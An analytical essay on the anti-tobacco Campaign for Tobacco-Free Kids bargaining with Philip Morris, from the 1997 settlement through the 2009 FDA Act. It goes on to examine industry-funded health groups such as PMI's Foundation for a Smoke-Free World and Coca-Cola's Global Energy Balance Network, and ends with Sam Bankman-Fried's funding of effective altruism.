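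The payment was smaller than it looked. In *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, a hostile but detailed 1997 account, Weissman pointed out that companies could deduct it from their taxes, which reduced the cost to about $221 billion. Paid over 25 years, that had a present value of about $122 billion at a 10% discount rate. The fines for missing the youth-smoking targets came to little more than five cents a pack. But Weissman accepted that the companies would raise prices by 60 to 70 cents a pack to cover their payments, and that Wall Street analysts expected this to reduce smoking by 10% to 15%.

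### The attack on the deal

The settlement's best-known critics were C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it claimed authority over cigarettes. They chaired an advisory committee for Congressman Henry Waxman, and the committee's plan for tobacco policy became a standard for judging the settlement. Kessler told a Senate committee that the settlement would give away much of what the FDA had just won in court. The American Cancer Society, one of the few health groups that leaned towards a settlement, also called its new hurdles for the FDA unjustified.

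Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, thought that if the worst industry won legal protection, every other industry would ask for it too. He also rejected Myers's view of the alternative, writing that campaigners were gaining ground every day and that a settlement would freeze their progress. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and two colleagues pointed out that the wording on the FDA's powers appeared to exempt exports.

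Some critics accused Myers of self-interest. The deal set aside $500 million a year for an independent non-profit to run anti-smoking campaigns, and they suspected that he had his own organisation in mind. Myers told Frontline that he had written that passage himself and that his group had promised not to accept any of the money.

He had a weaker answer on the legal protections. He said he had objected to any limit on punitive damages for past conduct, and the others had agreed to one on a day when he was absent. But as an adviser who disliked part of the deal, he could have stayed away from the press conference announcing it. He appeared there and called the deal, despite its flaws, the best opportunity to reduce the number of children who smoke.

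The critics were wrong to think that the FDA already had authority over cigarettes. Most legal observers in 1997 expected the courts to uphold that authority, so the deal seemed to give up some of it. In March 2000, however, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never granted it. The FDA then had no authority over cigarettes until 2009, whereas the 1997 deal would have given it heavily restricted authority more than a decade earlier.

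### What replaced it

Only Congress could change the FDA's powers or limit lawsuits, so the deal needed legislation. Senator John McCain's version left committee in April 1998. It would have cost the companies more than the deal and protected them less, and they campaigned against it. In June the bill fell three votes short of overcoming a filibuster.

The companies and the attorneys general then negotiated the Master Settlement Agreement, which they signed in November 1998. Neither Myers nor any other health representative took part directly. The table compares the two agreements, using Myers's testimony, Weissman's article and, for the 1998 payments, *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents.

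| | 1997 proposal | 1998 Master Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $206 billion, to 46 states |
| Public education | $1 billion in the first year, rising to $1.5 billion a year | $300 million a year, guaranteed for five years |
| Help for smokers to quit | $1 billion a year, later $1.5 billion | No money set aside |
| Sponsorship under a cigarette brand | None | One event or series per company |
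| FDA | Limited authority | Nothing |
| Lawsuits | State suits and class actions settled, future suits restricted | State suits settled, smokers still free to sue |

Myers blamed the weaker terms on lost bargaining power. After McCain's bill failed, the attorneys general could no longer offer the companies protection that required an act of Congress. Four of the states with the strongest cases had also settled separately, so the two payment totals are not directly comparable.

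He was defending his own deal, and his comparison omits what the public kept by rejecting it. Smokers could still bring class actions and seek punitive damages. Minnesota's attorney general said the state's lawsuit, which the 1997 deal would have ended, was close to forcing the release of 33 million pages of secret documents. Whether the movement did better in 1998 depends largely on whether those lawsuits and documents were worth more than a large, permanent education programme. Health groups also still had no federal regulator to turn to.

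### Project Sunrise

Internal papers made public through the litigation describe what Philip Morris hoped to gain from dealing with its opponents. In 1995 the company began a ten-year plan called Project Sunrise to make smoking, and itself, socially acceptable. In a 1996 planning document, it proposed to "drive a wedge" between anti-smoking groups, partly by allying with those that supported federal laws on youth smoking. Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise* reproduces this and other passages.

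Joshua Slavitt, a policy director at Philip Morris, recommended working with "moderate" groups to improve the company's credibility and divide the movement. The company would then present the groups that refused as extremists who wanted to ban cigarettes. He thought the company could advertise the cooperation if a group accepted an offer to work on youth smoking, and question the group's motives if it declined.

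In 1998 Philip Morris offered to fund an anti-smoking programme at 4-H, a national youth organisation. The national office accepted, but many state and local clubs refused after anti-smoking groups objected. The company concluded that it should start with local branches next time, because that would be harder for critics to detect.

The plan's connection to the Campaign is less clear. An internal presentation listed the Campaign among groups that Philip Morris had encouraged the federal government to investigate, which is hard to reconcile with courting it as a moderate. The surviving documents stop mentioning the project by name in 2000, before the serious bargaining over the FDA began. Campaigners had also been fighting over the 1997 talks for their own reasons, including whether anyone should trade away smokers' right to sue. The plan shows that the company expected to benefit from that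 disagreement, although the plan did not create it.

### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

Philip Morris had helped bring the lawsuit that kept the FDA from regulating cigarettes. In early 2000, shortly before it won that case, the company announced that it would accept some federal regulation. Five health groups, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, responded that the company should support the powers that the failed 1998 Senate bill would have given the FDA (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Groups Challenge Tobacco Giant to Match Rhetoric with Action* (2000)).

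Philip Morris supported FDA regulation partly to improve its image. McDaniel and Malone analysed about 3,000 of the company's internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. In a poll from March 2001, 50% of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. The company also ran 12 focus groups to find out which explanation for its new position people would believe. Participants found business reasons, such as predictable rules, more plausible than moral ones, so the company made predictability one of its main public messages.

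The poll is a rare measurement of what a company can gain from supporting a movement's cause. It recorded an immediate reaction to a single fact, so the effect may not have lasted. Still, a fall of 15 percentage points helps explain why Philip Morris would accept rules that cost it money.

Philip Morris expected regulation sooner or later, and thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a future Democratic one. Its advisers gave a Republican congressman draft talking points and a newspaper article for his FDA bill, while the company said publicly that it did not back the bill.

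Regulation might also make cigarettes look safer. In the company's research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*. Andrew von Eschenbach, then head of the FDA, warned Congress of a similar risk in 2007.

### From opposition to bargaining

The Campaign at first rejected the company's plan. In *Campaign Opposes Philip Morris' Cynical FDA Proposal*, published in April 2001, Myers called it a retreat from what the industry had accepted in 1997. The plan would not have let the FDA order the removal of nitrosamines, which cause cancer, even though companies knew how to reduce them.

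By 2003 the two sides were negotiating over a bill in Congress. The talks broke down that October, and Philip Morris said that health groups had insisted on letting the FDA ban cigarettes. Myers (2003), in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*, called this false and said that health groups had offered to leave that decision to Congress. He blamed the breakdown on a series of loopholes, including one that would have stopped states and cities from restricting tobacco marketing.

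Bargaining resumed not long after the walkout. In 2004 the Senate approved a bill that both the Campaign and Philip Morris supported, but the House did not pass it. Philip Morris, the only tobacco company in favour, called its support a "partnership", which dismayed the Campaign. Project Sunrise had recommended seeking much the same kind of publicity.

Members of Congress reintroduced very similar bills for the next five years. Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* quotes two congressional analysts who thought the 2007 version tried to balance the interests of Philip Morris and leading anti-tobacco groups. Much of a compromise from a Republican Congress was therefore still in place when Democrats won large majorities in 2008. The Campaign might have got more by starting again. But reopening the text could also have lost it the company's support and delayed the bill by several more years, and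 tobacco-state senators would have fought any version.

### The menthol exemption

The 2007 bill required a ban on artificial flavours in cigarettes within three months, but it exempted menthol. Most Black smokers in the United States smoke menthol cigarettes, and some research suggested that menthol made quitting harder.

In May 2008 the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network became the first group to leave the coalition behind the bill. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher who opposed the legislation, published parts of the Network's resolution in *NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation* (2008). The Network objected that no African American health organisation had been included or consulted when the bill was written, and that the industry had been allowed to help write it. It also asked how many more African Americans would die while officials studied menthol.

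Siegel blamed the exemption on the Campaign's wish to keep Philip Morris's support. That is plausible, but the main beneficiary was Lorillard, which made Newport, the leading menthol brand, and opposed the bill. Members of Congress may also have worried about banning a product that millions of their constituents smoked.

Whatever the reason, the Campaign had accepted a compromise whose burden fell mainly on people it had not consulted. The Network had been willing to support the bill and left because of its terms, whereas much of the anger at Myers in 1997 came from campaigners who thought nobody should deal with the industry at all.

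### The 2009 Act and its use

President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, after the Senate passed it 79 to 17. The table compares the Act's terms with Philip Morris's earlier aims, as McDaniel and Malone describe them.

| Issue | Philip Morris's aim around 2001 | The 2009 Act | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures and text on half of the front and back | No pictures on packs |
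| "Light" and "ultra light" | Keep the terms | Banned | Ban in force |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it entirely | FDA may reduce it, but not to zero | No limit in force |
| Claims of reduced risk | Judge by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge by the effect on the whole population | Rule in force |

Philip Morris lost most of these points in the text of the Act, which was much tougher than the company's 2001 proposal. This counts against the charge that the Campaign simply adopted the company's position. But the company did get the limit it wanted on the power to eliminate nicotine.

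The FDA has had much more trouble using its new powers. It chose nine picture warnings in 2011, but cigarette companies sued, and an appeals court struck the warnings down the next year. It issued 11 new warnings in 2020, and more lawsuits delayed those, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts. In 2026 another appeals court upheld the delay. It found that the FDA could adjust the warnings listed in the Act but had probably exceeded that power by adding two, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

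The FDA did not propose a menthol ban until 2022. It received 175,000 comments, of which 97% were form letters opposing the ban. Nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns by Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, or its rival Reynolds American. The Biden administration then shelved the proposal (The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026)). The letters may not have been decisive, since the proposal was politically risky in an election year anyway. But by leaving the decision to the FDA in 2009 instead of banning menthol along with the other flavours, Congress gave the companies another chance to fight.

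In January 2025 the FDA proposed reducing nicotine in cigarettes to a level that would not sustain addiction. Companies would have two years to comply after a final rule, so the limit could not take effect before 2027.

The FDA has also loosened enforcement for newer products. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, May 2026) reported that a change in FDA policy could put hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches on the market. Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued, arguing that the policy let e-cigarettes skip legally required review (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). In September, the agency announced that it would consider changing the review process itself (FDA, 2026).

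The 2009 bargain explains only part of this record. Judges and later administrations made most of these decisions, and a law written without Philip Morris would have faced many of the same lawsuits. Menthol is the clearest case of a concession in the Act leading to a long delay.

### Preemption

A federal law preempts state law when it stops states or cities from making stricter rules. Industries often want this because they would rather follow one national rule than fifty, and because a weak national rule then becomes the strongest in the country. Campaigners who win a modest federal law that includes preemption can therefore lose stronger rules in states that had gone further.

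Cigarette companies already had one such protection, a 1965 law that prevented states from requiring their own warnings on packs. Courts had also read it as blocking some lawsuits by smokers. When Senate staff drafted an FDA bill in 2000 that would have repealed this protection, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

Under the 2009 Act, states still cannot set their own standards for cigarette ingredients or warning labels, so Philip Morris kept much of what it wanted. But states can restrict sales, and the Act gave them new freedom to limit where and when companies advertise cigarettes. Massachusetts and California have banned the sale of menthol cigarettes, while no federal ban has taken effect.

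The Campaign's resistance to broader preemption in 2003 therefore looks well judged. If the final Act had also taken away the states' control over sales, opponents of menthol could not have turned to the states when the FDA gave up.

### What Philip Morris gained

Barker argued that the bill would help Philip Morris against its competitors, and one public-health critic suggested calling it the "Marlboro Protection Act". Advertising restrictions tend to favour brands smokers already know, and a large company can more easily afford to get new products approved. This fits Yandle's account of bootleggers.

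Philip Morris sold about half of all US cigarettes when the Act passed, and its share has since fallen somewhat below half. It might have fallen further without the Act, but there is no way to know.

Philip Morris's public standing improved while it was courting health groups. In its own polling, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the company rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% in 2000. By 2004, 41% thought it more responsible than other tobacco companies. The negotiations can explain only part of this change, because much of the early rise came before the company had negotiated seriously with the Campaign, and it was also advertising its charitable gifts. Philip Morris International, which became a separate company in 2008, later sought respectability by funding a foundation.

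### Who held the negotiations against the Campaign

The Campaign does not seem to have lost influence with lawmakers by negotiating. Waxman, who had organised opposition to the 1997 deal, sponsored the later FDA bill, and Kessler endorsed it as "a strong bill". President Clinton made Myers co-chair of a commission on tobacco farming in 2000, and the Justice Department called Myers as a witness in 2005. These events are signs of continued access and do not measure influence, but they would be unlikely if negotiating had seriously damaged the Campaign.

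Officials had little reason to think worse of a group for joining talks at their request. They also knew the industry wasn't paying for the Campaign's approval, which made that approval useful. In 2001, Philip Morris's lobbyist wanted a deal with Senator Edward Kennedy partly because one of the senator's aides had said he could win over health groups.

Fellow campaigners had more to lose. Many of them used the industry's bad reputation to win smoking bans and discourage politicians from accepting its help, so anything that made Philip Morris look responsible made their work harder, whatever happened to the Campaign's image. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty later applied a similar principle to governments, requiring them to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

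The Campaign's funding also protected it, because it depended on a foundation and large charities rather than on thousands of local activists who could cancel their memberships. By 2005 it had an annual budget of about $14 million and more than 130 member organisations, including the American Lung Association, which had opposed the 1997 settlement.

Some of the anger inside the movement was probably unavoidable, because activists who wanted to isolate the industry would have objected to any agreement with it. But the Network might not have left if Black health organisations had been consulted sooner about menthol. In 1997 the heads of the big health charities learned of the first meeting within hours. Consulting Black health organisations just as early would have given them a chance to change the terms, or at least made it harder for the Campaign to accept the exemption without an argument.

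## Health organisations funded by Philip Morris International and Coca-Cola

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids bargained with Philip Morris but took no money from it. In 2017 Derek Yach, who had once run the World Health Organization's tobacco programme, launched an anti-smoking charity funded entirely by Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States. Three years earlier, obesity researchers had started a network with money from Coca-Cola. In both cases, well-regarded health experts were working on questions that affected their funder's sales.

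### A foundation with one donor

PMI promised Yach's Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for 12 years, as Meyer (2017) reported in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*. The company wanted to replace cigarettes with other nicotine products, such as e-cigarettes and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. The Foundation funded research on these products, work on quitting, and help for tobacco farmers. Yach told an interviewer that he saw "a confluence of interest" more than a conflict.

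The annual pledge was about 1% of PMI's profits, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a history by University of Bath researchers who monitor the industry. The pledge was the Foundation's whole budget, and no other large donor ever appeared. A film director hired for the launch said gifts were coming from sources such as the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg's charity, but both denied it.

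A sole funder can shrink a group by paying it less, and PMI did so repeatedly. The table lists PMI's promises and payments in millions of dollars.

| Year | Promised in 2017 | Promised in September 2020 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 2019 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 2020 | 80 | 45 | 45 |
| 2021 | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 2023 | 80 | 35 | 140, including a final lump sum |

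In September 2020, the month of the revised pledge, the Foundation lost 14 people, about 38% of its staff, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World People*. Whatever PMI's reasons for the cuts, the remaining staff could see how much their jobs depended on the company.

### Article 5.3 and the refusals

The Foundation also faced an international rule about dealing with cigarette makers. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The treaty had 183 parties as of March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026).

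The article is a single sentence, so its practical meaning comes mostly from WHO guidelines, which are based on the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and preferably in public. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and the industry's money, except money a company has to pay under a law, a legal settlement or another enforceable agreement.

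Article 5.3 binds governments, not private charities, and the United States has never ratified the treaty. The rule therefore did not stop Yach from taking PMI's money or private American universities from taking money from the Foundation. It affected the Foundation mainly through organisations that chose to follow the rule's reasoning.

Within a week of the launch, the treaty's secretariat called the Foundation "a clear attempt to breach" the treaty (*WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Secretariat's statement*, 2017). On September 28, WHO (2017) said it would not work with the Foundation and urged governments and the public health community to do the same. It pointed out that PMI had spent about $24 million fighting Uruguay over large health warnings, in a case the company lost the year before.

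In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced that they would not take the Foundation's money. *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation* (Dyer, 2018) reports that two more had joined them by February 5. In their statement, published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2018), the deans said they considered the Foundation's money equivalent to the tobacco industry's.

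The deans did not object to all money from cigarette companies. They contrasted the Foundation with the Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking charity that the companies had to fund under the states' legal settlement with the industry, with no control over how it spent the money. PMI had chosen to fund the Foundation, was getting good publicity for it and could later give less.

The deans also listed questions whose answers might lead them to reconsider. The Foundation could have answered some of them itself, such as how it set its research agenda and whether a firewall separated it from PMI. Others were about PMI's conduct, including whether it had a timetable for phasing out cigarettes, and the Foundation could not change that conduct by improving its own bylaws.

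### The claim to independence

The Foundation said its bylaws prevented PMI from influencing how it spent money or chose its work. Yach cited these bylaws, the certificate of incorporation and the pledge agreement as proof. Two outside reviews of the documents disputed this, and one found "multiple loopholes". In September 2020 the Foundation published a new pledge agreement that changed "free from influence" to "free from improper influence". It added that nothing in the agreement prevented the Foundation from exchanging information with PMI.

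Tobacco Tactics also lists occasions when the Foundation and PMI seemed to act together. In January 2019, for example, they published similarly worded appeals for cooperation a day apart. Shared beliefs about harm reduction would explain similar arguments, but they do not explain why the Foundation used the branding of PMI's "Unsmoke" campaign in a video.

The Bath researchers are not neutral, because they belong to STOP, a watchdog network funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, which also pays for campaigns to restrict e-cigarettes. But much of their evidence comes from tax returns and agreements that anyone can check. The evidence shows that PMI had the means to influence the Foundation and that the two organisations' interests often matched, though it does not show that PMI dictated a research result.

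BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, announced in 2019 that it would return its grant from the Foundation, and the University of Cape Town refused further money after health staff objected. A scientific journal withdrew a planned special issue once its managing editors learned of the tobacco money. STAT (2024) reported that a 2018 world tobacco conference in South Africa banned Yach from attending, although he was born there.

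### How the news covered it

In *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, Watts and Freeman (2019) analysed 124 news articles from the six months after the Foundation's launch. They classed 51.6% as against it, 20.2% as in favour and 28.2% as neutral. The most common argument, which framed 36 articles, was that the Foundation was not credible because PMI funded it.

Of 29 articles about people or institutions turning the Foundation down, 21 were negative. Of the remaining articles, about 45% were negative and 25% positive. The boycott therefore made the coverage more negative, but negative articles outnumbered positive ones even when the story was about something else. PMI had a chance to reply, since 49 articles quoted or paraphrased it, compared with 47 for the WHO.

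Classifying an article's slant takes judgement, and one researcher coded all 124 articles, with others checking only five. The study also examined only what journalists wrote. The Foundation's reputation with the public may have been better than its press coverage, or most people may never have heard of it.

### The last payment and the new name

In October 2023 the Foundation announced that PMI's funding had ended and that Cliff Douglas would be its chief executive. Douglas, a lawyer, had spent decades fighting the tobacco industry, including five years at the American Cancer Society. He told STAT that he had made PMI "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away".

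Reports of PMI's final payment differ because some combine two payments into a total of $140 million. Legg's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's rebrand is imminent* lists them separately, as an annual grant of $17.5 million in July 2023 and a later termination payment of $122.5 million. The termination payment equals seven more years of the annual grant. In all, PMI paid $407 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, or about 42% of its original pledge.

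PMI called the split mutual. Glantz (2025), in *Global Action to End Smoking (formerly Foundation for a Smoke Free World)*, guessed that the company had stopped paying because health authorities never accepted the Foundation. The earlier cuts fit that explanation, but would also fit a wish to save money.

In May 2024 the Foundation became Global Action to End Smoking and promised never again to take money from tobacco companies or makers of non-medicinal nicotine, but its bylaws do not forbid such funding. Deborah Arnott, who led the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, had already called the Foundation's role "irredeemably tainted" (Asian Trader's *Formerly Philip Morris-backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry*). Richardson (2024) wrote in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts* that the renamed group's work still served PMI. The WHO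 repeated its refusal that summer in *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024).

### The harm-reduction case

Douglas mainly argued that fewer people would die if smokers who cannot or will not quit switched to a less dangerous source of nicotine. Nicotine is addictive, but other chemicals, mostly from burning tobacco, cause most smoking-related disease. In a 2018 survey, roughly 80% of doctors wrongly believed that nicotine directly contributes to cancer. Newsday reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and most experts consider vaping safer than smoking, though nobody yet knows its long-term effects.

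Supporters of harm reduction think restrictions on vaping can lead to more deaths. Several studies have linked bans on flavoured e-cigarettes to higher cigarette sales. Opponents worry that vaping will addict young people who would never have smoked, although teenage vaping in the United States fell by more than 60% between its 2019 peak and early 2024. This disagreement has split the anti-smoking movement, which Philip Morris had once planned to divide.

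Harm reduction has since gained some official support. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let 20 ZYN nicotine pouches carry a claim that using them instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases, including lung cancer.

If Douglas is right, the boycott of the Foundation may have slowed useful research. The WHO accepted in 2017 that harm reduction raised many unanswered questions, but said tobacco companies should not fund research into them. This is a reasonable rule given the industry's record, but it leaves open who should fund the research instead.

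Harm reduction may be right even if taking PMI's money was a mistake. The funding probably made the idea harder to defend, because opponents could attack the donor without addressing the evidence. Global Action still makes such attacks easier. In July 2026 it told readers of *Global Action Community Newsletters* about the decision on ZYN and its likely benefits for smokers without mentioning that PMI owns the brand.

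### Whether the group can recover

The best sign of recovery came in 2024, when the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, accepted a grant to study access to help with quitting. Its lead researcher told STAT that the institute would not have considered the grant before the split. San Diego State University's research foundation also became a grantee that year. In September 2026, Global Action to End Smoking (2026) announced a grant to the University of Chicago to help prospective kidney donors stop smoking. Cornell University is also a grantee, but its funding began before the split.

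Other audiences remain unconvinced. STOP's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Sheds Light* (2026) reports that Global Action received only $5,821 in new gifts in 2025. Grant payments had fallen from $27.7 million in 2022 to $13.1 million. In June 2025, Global Action let go of Douglas and Jeffrey Willett, a former American Heart Association executive who had joined only four months earlier. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was still warning against Global Action in March 2026.

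The group has no donor and so has to spend less, which is a simpler explanation than STOP's suggestion that researchers may be refusing its grants. It still had $115.4 million at the end of 2025, about $14 million less than a year earlier, so it could probably continue into the 2030s without raising more money. Since making its last payment, PMI can no longer cut the group's budget, but that payment also means the group has never had to win over another donor.

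It is therefore too early to say that industry funding taints a group forever. Global Action still depends on PMI's money and still promotes an approach that many of its critics would oppose whoever paid for it. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian, proposed a stricter test of independence, asking whether the group would call on cigarette makers to stop selling cigarettes. Douglas declined, saying that an immediate stop was "not real life", though he supported banning menthol and cutting nicotine in cigarettes. Those measures would hurt the industry, but public criticism of PMI itself would have been more persuasive evidence of independence.

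### The Global Energy Balance Network

Coca-Cola's research network, the Global Energy Balance Network, collapsed much faster. The company gave $1.5 million in 2014 to start it. Its leaders included its president, James Hill, an obesity researcher at the University of Colorado, and Steven Blair, an exercise scientist at the University of South Carolina. "Energy balance" is the difference between the calories people consume and the calories they burn. The network argued that public debate focused too much on food and drink and too little on exercise.

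Exercise has large health benefits, but for losing weight it usually matters less than consuming fewer calories. A company that sells sugary drinks had an interest in shifting attention from calories to exercise. Blair went further in a video, saying there was virtually no compelling evidence that fast food and sugary drinks were causing obesity.

Anahad O'Connor (2015) exposed Coca-Cola's role in a New York Times article, *Coca-Cola Funds Scientists Who Shift Blame for Obesity Away From Bad Diets*. The network's website had not named Coca-Cola as a funder until Yoni Freedhoff, a Canadian obesity doctor, asked who was paying. Coca-Cola had also registered the site. Hill said the network's members had not known how to register it themselves, and insisted that they, not Coca-Cola, were in charge.

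In September Coca-Cola published a list of the health research and partnerships it had funded since 2010, totalling almost $120 million. The University of Colorado returned $1 million in November, saying that the source of the money had distracted attention from the network's work. The University of South Carolina kept its $500,000.

Later that month the Associated Press published emails between Hill and Coca-Cola. The company had helped choose the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested material for its website. Hill had told an executive that he wanted to help the company "avoid the image of being a problem in peoples' lives". Coca-Cola's chief executive, Muhtar Kent, admitted that the company had not been open enough about its involvement, and its chief health and science officer, Rhona Applebaum, retired. The network closed about a week after the emails appeared,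 citing "resource limitations".

These emails are stronger evidence of company control than anything in the Foundation's bylaws. The network was a front group because its funder shaped its leadership and message. Its scientists may still have believed what they said. Blair had studied fitness for decades, and Coca-Cola could have picked researchers whose sincere views suited it.

The Foundation named PMI as its funder from the start, so it was not accused of hiding its donor, but the WHO still rejected it within weeks. Coca-Cola's network did face that accusation, and it had no large financial reserve when its funding became an embarrassment.

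In 2016 Coca-Cola said it would no longer pay more than half the cost of any scientific study. This rule requires a second funder, but a study can still depend heavily on a company that pays half its costs.

### Soda money as one source among many

Most health groups that take money from soda companies have other donors. *Sponsorship of National Health Organizations by Two Major Soda Companies* (2016) is by Daniel Aaron and Michael Siegel, the tobacco researcher who had opposed the 2009 cigarette law. They found 96 US health groups that Coca-Cola or PepsiCo had sponsored between 2011 and 2015, including the American Diabetes Association. Over the same period, the two companies lobbied against more than two dozen public health bills meant to reduce soda consumption or improve nutrition.

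Nearly all 96 groups had taken money from Coca-Cola. That count partly reflects the list the company published in 2015, which made its gifts easier to find, so the study doesn't reliably show which company gave more. It also can't show whether sponsorship changed what the groups said. A diabetes charity might have stayed out of a soda tax campaign anyway, because such campaigns are expensive and divide donors.

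Save the Children campaigned for soda taxes in several states and cities, including Mississippi and Philadelphia, but in October 2010 it told fellow campaigners that it would stop. That December, William Neuman reported in the New York Times article *Save the Children Breaks With Soda Tax Effort* that the charity was seeking a large grant from Coca-Cola at the time.

Carolyn Miles, Save the Children's chief operating officer, denied any connection. She said the charity had decided that soda taxes were too controversial among its supporters and did not fit the way it worked. This is plausible, since the charity is better known for relief and education than for tax campaigns. It had also campaigned for soda taxes after receiving $5 million from PepsiCo in 2009, so soda company money alone had not stopped it from doing so.

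A charity has more reason to avoid offending a company while a grant is under discussion than after the money has arrived. Save the Children's executives could have thought of the soda tax without Coca-Cola mentioning it. The charity stopped campaigning on one issue, whereas the Global Energy Balance Network argued Coca-Cola's case. A group with many donors can drop an issue without outsiders being able to tell whether money was the reason.

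## Effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, belonged to the effective altruism movement he funded, whereas Philip Morris International and Coca-Cola were outsiders to the health causes they paid for. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and threats to humanity's long-term future, such as pandemics and advanced AI.

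Bankman-Fried met Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, in 2013 while studying at MIT. MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give" by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that promotes the movement. They planned to donate half the profits, and two of the movement's donors supplied the initial funding. In TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), a former engineer recalled that the pitch to recruits was "This is an EA thing".

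FTX followed in 2019. Bankman-Fried's fortune at one point exceeded $22 billion, and he promised to give all of it away. By the time FTX failed, he "seemed to embody" effective altruism, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022).

### The Future Fund and the campaign money

Most of his giving to the movement's long-term causes went through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

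| Area | Grants and investments | Millions of dollars | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 61 | 34 | 26% |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | 30 | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence, mainly safety | 76 | 20 | 15% |
| Everything else | 95 | 48 | 36% |

*Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the total had reached $160 million by September 1. About a fifth of it went to organisations connected to MacAskill, an adviser to the fund. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders their own budgets to hand out and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Nearly half of its grants were under $50,000, and many paid the living costs of one student or researcher.

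Bankman-Fried also spent about $40 million on the 2022 US elections, according to federal records cited in CBS News' *Sam Bankman-Fried donated over $40 million in the 2022 election cycle*. Of this, $27 million went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that campaigned for pandemic preparedness. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates.) Protect Our Future spent $10 million on one candidate, Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon. Bankman-Fried later said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but had made the Republican donations through channels that hid his name.

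Prosecutors put his political spending much higher. Cohen's *Sam Bankman-Fried Accused Of Using $100 Million In Stolen Funds* reported their claim that he spent more than $100 million of customers' money on campaign contributions and used the resulting influence to lobby for rules that would help FTX grow. Protect Our Future denied that it served his crypto interests. But in Yandle's terms he was both a Baptist and a bootlegger, because a politician who welcomed him as a donor worried about pandemics was also dealing with the head of a company that wanted something from Congress.

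### The collapse and the unpaid grants

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. The Future Fund's team resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2026, and his petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in late October, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

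Small recipients had few other sources of funding. According to the Reuters report in Awesome Capital's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, dropped out when his funding disappeared, and other researchers tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. The news organisation ProPublica had received only the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, but could continue the work with other money.

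Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invited applications from people whom FTX's fund had never paid and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It gave individuals $753,162 to help them change course, in addition to its grants to organisations. At the same time, it paused most of its grants for long-term causes, so the movement temporarily lost much of Open Philanthropy's support as well as losing FTX as a large donor.

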